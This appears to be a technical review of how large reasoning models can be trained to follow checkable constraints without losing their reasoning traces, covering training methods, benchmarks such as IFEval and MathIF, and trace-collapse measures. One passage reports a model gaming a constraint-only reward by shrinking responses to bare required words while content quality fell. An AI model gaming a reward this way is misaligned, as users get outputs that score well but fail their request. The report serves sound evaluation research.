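# Strengthening instruction following in large reasoning models without losing their reasoning traces

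## Reasoning traces, instructions and the training that shapes both

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, and the text after it, which the user reads, is the response. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, and many smaller open models have followed. These models do well in mathematics, science and programming, but they are less dependable at tasks that sound much easier, such as keeping to a word limit, writing in a given language or ending on a given phrase. Requirements like these, which a short program can check, are called constraints. Developers can train a reasoning model further to satisfy more constraints, but this can shorten, empty or break the trace and reduce accuracy on hard problems.

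### What a reasoning model writes

Take a request with a small problem and two constraints. A train covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours; how long does it need for 252 kilometres at the same speed? Answer in fewer than 40 words, and finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?", with nothing after it. Both constraints are of kinds that Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built into MathIF, a benchmark that attaches constraints to mathematics problems. An output that gets everything right looks like this:

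| Part of the output | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening delimiter | a tag containing the word "think" |
| Reasoning trace | The speed is 180 / 2.5 = 72 km/h. Then 252 / 72 = 3.5 hours. Wait, check that: 72 × 3.5 = 252. Fine. The answer must stay under 40 words and end with the fixed phrase. |
| Closing delimiter | the same tag with a slash |
| Response | At 72 km/h the train needs 3.5 hours to cover 252 km. Any other questions? |

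Real traces are far longer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that outputs averaged over 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) during the training of the Olmo 3 reasoning models. These fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI have 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The model normally writes both delimiters, though some prompt templates supply the opening one. Software then uses them to separate the trace from the response. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) delete the trace before they score any answer, so a word limit applies only to the response.

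A reasoning model can fail in its response or in the structure that separates the response from the trace. A response can be correct and still break a constraint. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that solves its problem but omits the format and the code that the user asked for. The structure fails if the model never writes the closing delimiter, because the software then cannot detect where the trace ends. The reasoning becomes part of the response, and a 15-word answer that would otherwise meet its word limit exceeds it.

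### How training produces the two abilities

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, about 5.5 trillion tokens for the larger Olmo 3. The resulting base model has plenty of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given one quiz question, it may well continue with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions often appear in lists in its training text. This example is from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, which is everything developers do to the base model afterwards.

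Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects requests $x$ with good outputs $y$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives those outputs a higher probability. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the target output. The sum runs over every one of them, so the model picks up the form of its targets as readily as their content. Targets with long traces teach it to write long traces. Targets that open with the answer teach it to open with the answer, and nothing in the formula marks the missing trace as an accident of the dataset. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains on pairs of outputs, one better than the other.

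Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no target text. The model writes its own attempts and a program scores them: whether the number matches the known answer, whether the code passes its tests, whether the response has fewer than 40 words. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used two rewards of equal weight for a model called R1-Zero, one for accuracy and one for putting the reasoning between the delimiters. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of outputs for the same question (sixteen in these runs) and gives output $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

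$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Training makes outputs with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all sixteen succeed, or all fail, there is nothing to compare, and Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups from training.

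Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model's weights less than supervised fine-tuning does. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which reinforcement learning updates were sparse and the model forgot less than under supervised fine-tuning, because it stayed close to its starting point.

Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. Because $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices, they hold few weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than one per cent as many. This makes LoRA a common choice for adapting a model on a modest dataset. It can help preserve the model's existing behaviour,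 but it does not guarantee that the reasoning trace will be preserved.

Either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can produce long traces. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero without worked examples, giving the base model a template and the two rewards. Over the run, its average output grew longer and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Smaller models more often learn to write traces by imitation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think started from about 2.3 million examples with traces written by two stronger reasoning models. Most current reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, a recipe that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls dominant.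 The same survey describes an open dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or mostly draws out what the base model could already do given enough attempts. The dispute matters here because a model that has stopped writing traces may still have the ability those traces drew on.

Models learn to follow instructions from examples of doing so, or from rewards for it. R1-Zero was trained with rewards on mathematics, code and logic, and it scored 46.6% on IFEval, a standard test made of constraints that a program can check. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on general examples and general rewards, scored 83.3%. Ettinger and colleagues isolated the effect of examples better by adding up to 100,000 instruction-following examples, each with its own trace, to a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples. IFEval rose from 35.7 to 70.4 while the score on the MATH benchmark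 barely changed, from 74.6 to 74.5, although one coding score dropped from 35.4 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect if the reward includes constraints. Olmo 3's reward did, and Morrison and colleagues report a gain of 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests over the preceding stage. The choice of examples and rewards seems to matter more than the choice of training stage.

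### The two directions of the problem

The first direction is that training for long reasoning can weaken compliance. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compares released models from the same series that went through different post-training. These are their instruction-following scores:

| Series | Fine-tuned on direct answers | Fine-tuned on long traces | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
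|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.8 | 49.9 | 29.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4 | 82.4 | 52.8 |

Every long-trace model scores roughly 4 to 14 points below its directly tuned counterpart. The last column is erratic, and its two very low scores both belong to Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers applied reinforcement learning straight to a base model. Without an instruction stage, the model probably scores low more because it was never taught to follow instructions than because training destroyed that ability. The models compared here also come from different teams that used different data. Fu and colleagues, who ran the training themselves from common base models, found smaller declines in most of their runs.

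A model can be strong at reasoning and still weak at following instructions. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model that a single researcher built from scratch. Logos ranks second of 30 models in mathematics, but Vollmer lists instruction following among its weak points.

Second, training for compliance can damage the trace. Ordinary instruction datasets pair a request with an answer that has no trace, and the supervised loss rewards the model for reproducing that answer alone. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) named the result, in which the model still produces plausible and often correct answers but stops producing complete, non-empty traces. All the paper's main runs used LoRA, which did not prevent the collapse. Weight merging, which combines a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one with little or no training,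 carries a related risk because the instruction-tuned model does not use thinking delimiters. In a milder form of damage, the trace remains but scores in mathematics, science or code fall.

Neither effect always occurs, as the steady MATH score in the Olmo 3 trial suggests. Later sections cover how general each one is. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and may not apply to much larger ones.

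### Why the trace is worth keeping

A developer who cared only about instruction following could drop the reasoning trace. Ettinger and colleagues do something close to this in Olmo 3 Instruct, a sibling model that answers directly, because they think a trace adds little to everyday chat and makes users wait.

On hard problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose with the length of its outputs, but training changed other things too, so this alone doesn't show that the longer traces caused the gain. Comparisons between sibling models have the same weakness. On *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, the reasoning variant usually beats the instruction-tuned one, but in the Ministral family the reasoning models do worse, sometimes much worse. Those siblings differ in more than the trace, because the reasoning branch starts again from the pre-trained checkpoint and uses its own data (*Ministral 3*,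 2026). Runs that differ only in the permitted length provide better evidence. When Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average mathematics accuracy was 29% with outputs capped at 1,000 tokens and 40% with a cap of 4,000.

Developers can also read the trace to look for the step where a solution went wrong or the model lost track of a constraint. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, which made it harder to read, so DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language and accepted slightly lower performance. DeepSeek also found that traces on general requests helped the model identify format constraints and the structure the user wanted. Traces can therefore help a model follow instructions, and a method that sacrifices reasoning traces for instruction following, or the reverse, may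 be giving up more than it needs to.

A reasoning trace cannot guarantee that the answer is correct. The first-person, conversational tone of DeepSeek-R1's traces comes partly from editing. Annotators rewrote early traces to sound more natural, a language model applied the style to more data, and the developers trained on the result. A trace may therefore read like honest working because of this editing. Twist and colleagues found in a small audit that the traces that survived fine-tuning were about as correct as before, but they decline to conclude that those traces contributed to the answers. They warn that taking a well-formed trace as a sign of trustworthy reasoning could create false confidence. The case for keeping traces rests on their benefits for accuracy and inspection, and both need checking after any further training.

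### Why developers adapt a finished model

Starting again from the base model and training both abilities together is possible in principle, but the cost makes it unattractive. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues count about 1.12 million GPU-hours for the stages shared by the reasoning and instruction-tuned models, from pre-training through a first round of fine-tuning on traces. The remaining stages took about 97,000 GPU-hours for the reasoning model and about 7,000 for the instruction-tuned one. Ettinger and colleagues report that the same project took roughly 47 days of pre-training and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

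Retraining a reasoning model takes a lot of computing, even if it starts from the base model and skips pre-training, because the model's outputs are long. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning used 87% of the energy for the stages specific to the larger Olmo 3 Think. Of all the computing for Olmo 3, 82% went on trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings rather than on final runs. Anyone who changes the recipe has to repeat some of that search.

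Restarting training is often impossible because many developers publish the finished weights but not the training data. For some models, such as Qwen3-32B, they have not released a base model either.

The remaining options are further training on the published weights or a merge. Suitable training data is scarce because someone has to write or generate a long trace for every example, and Huang and colleagues add that further training often reduces a model's general ability somewhat. An organisation usually has a fairly small collection of its own requests and approved answers, without traces.

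## Measuring instruction following and trace survival on the same outputs

A developer can find out how a round of training or a merge changed a reasoning model by running the original and changed models on the same prompts and comparing the outputs. For each output, the developer records whether the answer is right, which constraints the response meets and whether the reasoning trace is intact. Averages from separate tests are less useful because they can't show, for instance, that a model kept to its word limits mostly on the problems it got wrong.

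### Scoring constraints

Hard accuracy gives a response credit only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. Soft accuracy is the share of constraints that it meets. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, let $\mathbb{I}(C_i)$ be 1 if the response meets constraint $C_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Fu and colleagues then define

$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i), \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i),$$

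and average each over all prompts.

The train problem from the previous section has a 40-word limit and a fixed closing phrase. If we add a ban on commas, the model might respond, "At 72 km/h, the train needs 3.5 hours to cover 252 km. Any other questions?" The length and ending are fine, but the response has a comma after "km/h", so soft accuracy is 2/3 and hard accuracy is 0. Neither score measures whether the answer is correct, which it is here.

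Hard accuracy depends heavily on how many constraints each prompt has. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-0.6B had a hard accuracy of 49% with one constraint, 23% with two and 12% with three, while its soft accuracy stayed between 49% and 54%. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the model met each constraint independently about half the time (0.49² ≈ 0.24 and 0.49³ ≈ 0.12). Hard accuracies from tests with different numbers of constraints are therefore not comparable.

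The most common test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types, such as a word count, a language or JSON format. Its prompt-level accuracy is the same as hard accuracy. Its instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints in the test that are met, so a prompt with three constraints counts three times.

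IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level scores each come in a strict and a loose version. The loose version accepts a response if it passes either as written or after removing any combination of its first line, its last line, and its asterisks for bold or italics. This accepts a correct closing phrase that the model put in bold, but it can also pass a response that exceeds its word limit, because deleting a line shortens it. In 2023, GPT-4's scores on the same outputs ranged from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level, loose), so an IFEval score is hard to interpret unless the report says which of the four it is.

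IFBench tests constraints that models are less likely to have been trained on. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 constraint types absent from IFEval, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 prompts. They argue that most models overfit IFEval's 25 types. One of their models, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with extra reinforcement learning on constraints, scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, though, since they deliberately chose challenging constraints.

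### Joint accuracy and MathIF

Neither IFEval nor IFBench checks whether the response did what the user asked for, so a model's score can rise while its responses get worse. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench, and rewarded it only for meeting constraints. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and some outputs contained little more than the required words. The IFBench score still rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, while the score on AdvancedIF, whose expert-written marking criteria also cover content, fell from 39.2% to 37.4%.

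MathIF avoids this problem because every prompt has a known answer. Fu and colleagues drew 90 problems each from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad, and added all 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, for a total of 420. The benchmark has 15 constraint types: one on length, four on wording or language, seven on format and three on how the response begins or ends. A third of the prompts have a single constraint, a third have one of 30 pairs of constraints, and a third have one of 15 triples. They removed incompatible combinations and checked by hand that no constraint contradicted its problem.

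Joint accuracy is the share of outputs that solve the problem and also meet every constraint. It can't be calculated from the two separate averages alone. If a share $c$ of outputs is correct and a share $h$ meets every constraint, joint accuracy can be anything from $\max(0,\, c+h-1)$ to $\min(c, h)$. For Qwen3-14B, 64.3% of outputs are correct and 50.7% meet every constraint (hard accuracy), so joint accuracy could be anywhere from 15.0% to 50.7%. Where the model falls in this range matters to a user who needs the right answer in the right format. In the four models that Fu and colleagues broke down, outputs that did both were rarer than outputs that did only one or only the other.

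Running the same problems without constraints also helps. If accuracy falls only when the constraints are present, the model can probably still reason but is hindered by the constraints.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge the content. In LIFT-Bench, Goldstein and colleagues' own benchmark, models write structured documents and a language model judges whether each section covers what it should. The judge's F1 score against human annotators, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.73.

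### Did the trace survive?

Twist and colleagues sort every output into one of four classes according to its trace:

| Class | What the output contains |
|---|---|
| Valid | A complete, non-empty trace that software can separate from the response |
| Empty | Thinking delimiters with nothing between them |
| Missing | No trace that software can extract |
| Truncated | A trace that begins but never properly ends |

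The share of outputs in each class gives the valid, empty, missing and truncated rates, which add up to 100%. The sorting software must account for the model's prompt template. Olmo 3's template, for instance, supplies the opening delimiter, so the output contains only the closing one, and a script that looks for a pair would classify a valid trace as missing. Twist and colleagues released a library, ThinkPack, that handles these differences, and its labels agreed with theirs on all 100 outputs they inspected by hand.

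Truncation has two causes that need different fixes. The model may reach the limit on output length, or it may stop before closing the trace. After one fine-tuning run, Olmo 3 7B truncated 41.8% of its outputs on chemistry questions, nearly all of them at the limit of 32,768 tokens. On GSM8K it truncated 55.1%, and nearly all of those had stopped early. A higher limit might let some of the chemistry outputs finish, but it would not help outputs that stopped early. The limit should also be the same before and after training, because changing it may itself change the results.

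### Splitting overall accuracy

With these classes, one can split accuracy by whether the trace is valid. Let $V$ be the valid reasoning rate, $A_{\text{valid}}$ the accuracy among outputs with a valid trace and $A_{\text{other}}$ the accuracy among the rest. Overall accuracy is

$$A = V \cdot A_{\text{valid}} + (1 - V) \cdot A_{\text{other}}.$$

In one of Twist and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-8B answered GSM8K problems after fine-tuning on chemistry answers that had no traces. In round numbers, $V$ was 60%, $A_{\text{valid}}$ was 98% and $A$ was 80%. Outputs with valid traces contribute 0.60 × 98 = 58.8 points. The other 21.2 points must come from the 40% of outputs without one, so $A_{\text{other}}$ is 21.2 / 0.40 = 53%. (The unrounded figures give 51%.)

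The model had scored 95% before fine-tuning. Its valid rate and its accuracy with a valid trace show that it is still almost always right when it completes a trace, but fails to complete one four times in ten. Overall accuracy alone would not distinguish it from a model that always produces a valid trace but has become worse at arithmetic and gets only 80% of the answers right.

The 53% averages two very different groups, outputs with an empty trace (21.7% of all outputs) and outputs with a truncated one (18.2%). Truncated outputs seem to have scored zero. Before fine-tuning, outputs with valid traces already accounted for all of the model's accuracy (98.4% × 96.8% ≈ 95.3%), so the few truncated ones added nothing. If truncated outputs also scored zero after fine-tuning, the model answered correctly in about 93% of the outputs with an empty trace. That would mean it hardly needed a trace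 for these easy problems, and that nearly all of the lost accuracy came from truncated traces. Empty traces would presumably lower accuracy more on harder problems.

Overall accuracy sometimes doesn't reveal a drop in the valid rate. On the chemistry questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 29% to 54% while its valid rate fell from 73% to zero.

$A_{\text{valid}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ cover different problems. A model may happen to keep its traces on the easy questions, so the difference between 98% and 53% doesn't measure how much a trace helps. $A_{\text{valid}}$ also becomes unstable when few valid traces remain, and Twist and colleagues don't report it when there are ten or fewer.

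Hard accuracy and joint accuracy are worth splitting in the same way. An unclosed trace counts towards the response's word limit, so hard accuracy can fall solely because of broken traces, even if the model follows instructions as well as before when its trace is intact.

### Forced and free accuracy

When a model no longer writes traces, a developer can insert the opening delimiter to make it start one and check whether it can still reason. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, calls accuracy under this condition forced accuracy. Free accuracy is the model's accuracy when nothing is inserted.

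On 221 problems from MATH-500, Qwen3.5-9B-Base had a free accuracy of 74.7% and a forced accuracy of 94.7%. The problems and weights were the same, so the 20-point gap reflects how the model starts its output rather than what it can solve. A similarly wide gap after fine-tuning suggests that the model has mostly lost the habit of opening a trace. If forced accuracy has also fallen, the damage extends beyond the first few tokens, but the ability may still be there, since Sheikh restored almost all of one model's lost accuracy with a few more training updates.

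Free and forced accuracy can't be compared if the prompt template always supplies the opening delimiter, because every run is then forced. A model that has learned to write empty traces may close the trace immediately even when forced to open one, so the valid rate is needed for forced runs too. Free accuracy can also stay fairly high without any delimiters, because some models reason in plain text in the response. One of Sheikh's models often did this and kept 74.2% free accuracy after training on bare answers.

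### How big a difference has to be

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those it could have contained, so every score has some sampling error. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Twist and colleagues use 256 questions per test, so a valid rate of 60% has a standard error of about 3 points. A hard accuracy of 20% on MathIF's 420 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is roughly 6 points for the first result and 4 for the second. The standard error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, and at exactly those values it gives zero. Twist and colleagues use Wilson intervals instead, which for 0 out of 256 extend up to 1.5%.

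Pairing results prompt by prompt is the better way to compare a model before and after training. Suppose hard accuracy on MathIF rises from 20% to 25%, that is, from 84 prompts to 105. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, and its confidence interval includes zero. Now suppose that 35 prompts went from fail to pass, 14 went from pass to fail, and the other 371 stayed the same. The standard error of the paired difference is only 1.6 points, and the interval runs from about 2 to 8. Pairing only requires keeping the individual results. It is less straightforward for accuracy with a valid trace, because the set of valid outputs changes.

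Repeated sampling helps as well. A reasoning model usually gives different outputs to the same prompt, and this noise shrinks if one averages over several. With $K$ outputs per question, Miller's variance for the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's expected score on a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its score from one attempt to the next. Extra samples reduce only the second term. Across a large number of model pairs, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this second kind of noise is usually the larger one. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference that counts as significant falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging together.

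A single year of AIME has just 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In Miller's example of a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and 5.4 with 32. More attempts can't bring it below 5.3, because 30 problems are a limited sample of mathematics in general. But when a developer compares two versions of a model on the same 30 problems, more attempts can reduce the error further, since the difficulty of the problems largely cancels out. If it cancels completely, the standard error of the difference falls from 10.5 points with one attempt to 1.9 with 32. Four attempts are too few for most purposes. Sheikh used four on each of 59 AIME problems, got intervals of about ±13 to 16 points, and treated the results as descriptive only.

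Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature until the model always gives the same output. This changes the model's behaviour and can move the noise into the differences between questions, where averaging can't remove it.

None of these intervals accounts for the variation between training runs. When Sheikh repeated a fine-tuning comparison with different training problems and random seeds, the estimated damage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. Even with a narrow interval, a single run can be a poor guide to the method's effect in another run.

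### What these measures miss

A valid trace can be a single sentence, so the valid rate would miss a model that cuts its traces to a tenth of their length but still closes them. Median trace length is easy to record and can reveal this damage. After a harsh round of training on bare answers, the median forced output of one of Sheikh's models was 103 tokens, against 1,294 for a model that the same training had left unharmed. The valid rate would also have revealed the damage in that case, because most of the short outputs never closed their trace.

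The valid rate also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. For the audit mentioned earlier, Twist and colleagues had another language model assess 100 valid traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after, step by step and without seeing the final answer. This is a reasonable spot check, but it covers one model and one easy benchmark. Faithfulness, meaning whether the trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer, is even harder to assess, and none of the measures in this section address it.

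Finally, training data can overlap with the tests. All 15 of MathIF's constraint types are also among IFEval's 25, and developers often build training data from the IFEval list. A model trained that way has practised every type of constraint in MathIF, even if it has never seen the problems. It may also have practised the same range of numbers. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on the test's constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test had 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower than a model trained on the test's own range. If a model was trained on IFEval-style constraints, a gain on MathIF is weak evidence that it follows instructions better in general, unless it also improves on IFBench or another test with unfamiliar constraints.

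## Why longer reasoning weakens compliance, and what helps at inference time

In 2025, Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.71% of its responses, and compliance fell as traces grew longer. They suggested that a long trace puts so much text between the instruction and the response that the model fails to apply the constraint. If so, a developer could improve compliance without any training by shortening the trace or repeating the constraint at its end. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support this explanation, and other causes seem to matter at least as much.

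### MathIF's results in 2025

Model size was a poor predictor of compliance. Qwen3-4B had a hard accuracy of 44.05%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has more than 15 times as many parameters, had 41.43%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B reached only 15.47%.

Adding constraints to the prompt also made 21 of the 23 models solve fewer math problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 72.62% to 70.00%, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. The six distilled R1 models, which learned their traces by imitation alone, lost between 19% and 40% of their correct answers. Imitation can't fully explain these losses, because s1-32B learned the same way and lost only 3%.

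Compliance also varied with the problem. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73.33% of GSM8K problems but only 18.33% of AIME problems. Harder problems generally get longer traces, so it is difficult to attribute lower compliance to distance alone.

### Training for longer traces

Fu and colleagues' own training runs started from four Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the fine-tuning runs they used about 18,000 correct mathematics solutions by QwQ-32B, with traces of up to 8,192 tokens. These are the results for the two larger models, in per cent:

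| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, hard accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.95 | 13.59 | 9.76 | 20.68 |
| Fine-tuning on long traces | 7.86 | 23.10 | 8.09 | 29.11 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 | 8.57 | 40.65 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 | 7.85 | 32.61 |
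| The same, with a small reward for thinking delimiters | 14.52 | 24.80 | 7.86 | 32.66 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost half its compliance after fine-tuning, far more than sampling error could explain. The evidence is weaker for the other three models. Nearly all of their runs ended below the starting point, but by at most about 2 points, which is roughly the standard error of such a difference on 420 prompts. These base models also had little compliance to lose. A hard accuracy of 7% or 8% may be close to what a model gets by accident, for instance by leaving out a forbidden word it would not have used anyway.

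The training data was all mathematics, so these runs can't show whether the long traces or the absence of instructions caused the damage. The reinforcement learning runs with capped outputs, mentioned in the first section, varied length more directly by giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B no reward for any output that exceeded the cap.

| Cap during training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
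|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Soft accuracy falls with every increase in the cap. Hard accuracy mostly falls too, but the 4.8-point difference between the shortest and longest caps has a standard error of about 2.6 points if we treat the two scores as independent, and there was only one run per cap. The trade-off between mathematics and compliance also varies with the cap. The 4,000-token run gained about 4 points in mathematics and lost almost no compliance, while doubling the cap again brought no further gain in mathematics and lowered compliance by a few points. A developer choosing a cap should probably look for the point where mathematics accuracy levels off rather than assume that every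 extra token of reasoning reduces compliance.

### Is distance the cause?

Much of the evidence for the distance explanation is correlational. Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs of three models into six bins by trace length, and both hard and soft accuracy fell from the shortest traces to the longest. But the bins with longer traces also contain harder problems. Outputs were also capped at 16,384 tokens, so some of the longest traces may have hit the cap before the model gave a response.

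The correlation nearly disappears on IFEval, whose prompts are mostly everyday writing tasks. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared responses to a plain prompt with responses to one that asked the model to think step by step first, then correlated the change in score with reasoning length. Across 13 models, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, with no clear pattern. Reasoning on these prompts is presumably much shorter than on competition mathematics, so an effect that only appears after thousands of tokens could still exist.

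Interventions provide better evidence because they change the trace length on the same problems, so problem difficulty can't explain the results. Fu and colleagues lengthened the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of additions from two to eight. However, the test covered only one small model and the 90 easiest problems in MathIF. Making a model continue after it has finished an easy problem may also confuse it for reasons unrelated to the distance between the instruction and the answer.

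The other intervention added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the constraint. Compliance rose in all three models tested, most in Qwen3-32B. The distance explanation predicts this, but a reminder might help wherever it appears. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that inserts the constraint at the very start of the trace, almost as far from the response as the original prompt. Accuracy on IFEval still rose by 3 to 7 points. Nearness to the response therefore can't be the only reason reminders work. An early reminder may instead lead the model to plan around the constraint.

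Li and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Let $C$ be the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the attention that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at generation step $t$. Their measure, constraint attention, is the average over those tokens:

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

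Constraint attention was usually lower while the model wrote its answer if it had reasoned first. Part of this drop is expected because attention weights sum to one over all visible tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly, 2,000 tokens of reasoning after a 200-token prompt would cut each token's share from 0.5% to 0.045%. The more informative result is that the drop was larger, on average, when reasoning had made compliance worse than when it had helped. That fits diluted attention, but the detailed plots come from models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they don't show that lower attention caused the failures.

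### The same weights with and without a trace

Some models let the user switch the reasoning trace off, so researchers can study its effect without any difference in training. Senthil Kumar (*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, 2026) ran five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval in both modes. With the trace on, strict prompt-level accuracy was only 0.55 to 3.52 points lower. Of four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, one scored the same in both modes and the other three scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher with the trace on.

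These changes are small compared with the gap of roughly 4 to 14 points between the long-trace models and their directly tuned siblings described in the first section. The difference in training therefore probably contributes more to that gap than writing a trace does.

The small averages hide a lot of movement. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse in the Qwen3 models, and 19% to 24% did in the Hunyuan models. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraint types by how they changed in Qwen3:

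| Group | Examples | Average change with the trace on, Qwen3 | Range across the four Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Total word count, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | No commas, all lowercase, a fixed closing phrase | −8.5 points | −5.3 to −9.6 |

The Qwen3 figures partly follow from his grouping, since he put the constraints that got worse into one group. The Hunyuan results are a fairer test because he fixed the groups beforehand, and the signs held in all four models.

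Response length explains much of the loss in precision. A single comma breaks a ban on commas, and a longer response has more chances to include one. If each sentence had a 2% chance of containing a comma, a ten-sentence response would comply 82% of the time and a twenty-sentence response 67%. With the trace on, the average Qwen3 response was 11 to 67 words longer, mostly because a few responses grew much longer. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of responses of similar length, the precision loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out the prompts on which reasoning changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss length explains.

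Li and colleagues saw something similar when they read the IFEval outputs by hand. Reasoning often led a model to add a well-meant explanation, translation or closing remark that broke the constraint. In other cases the model planned the content carefully but failed to follow a simple mechanical rule.

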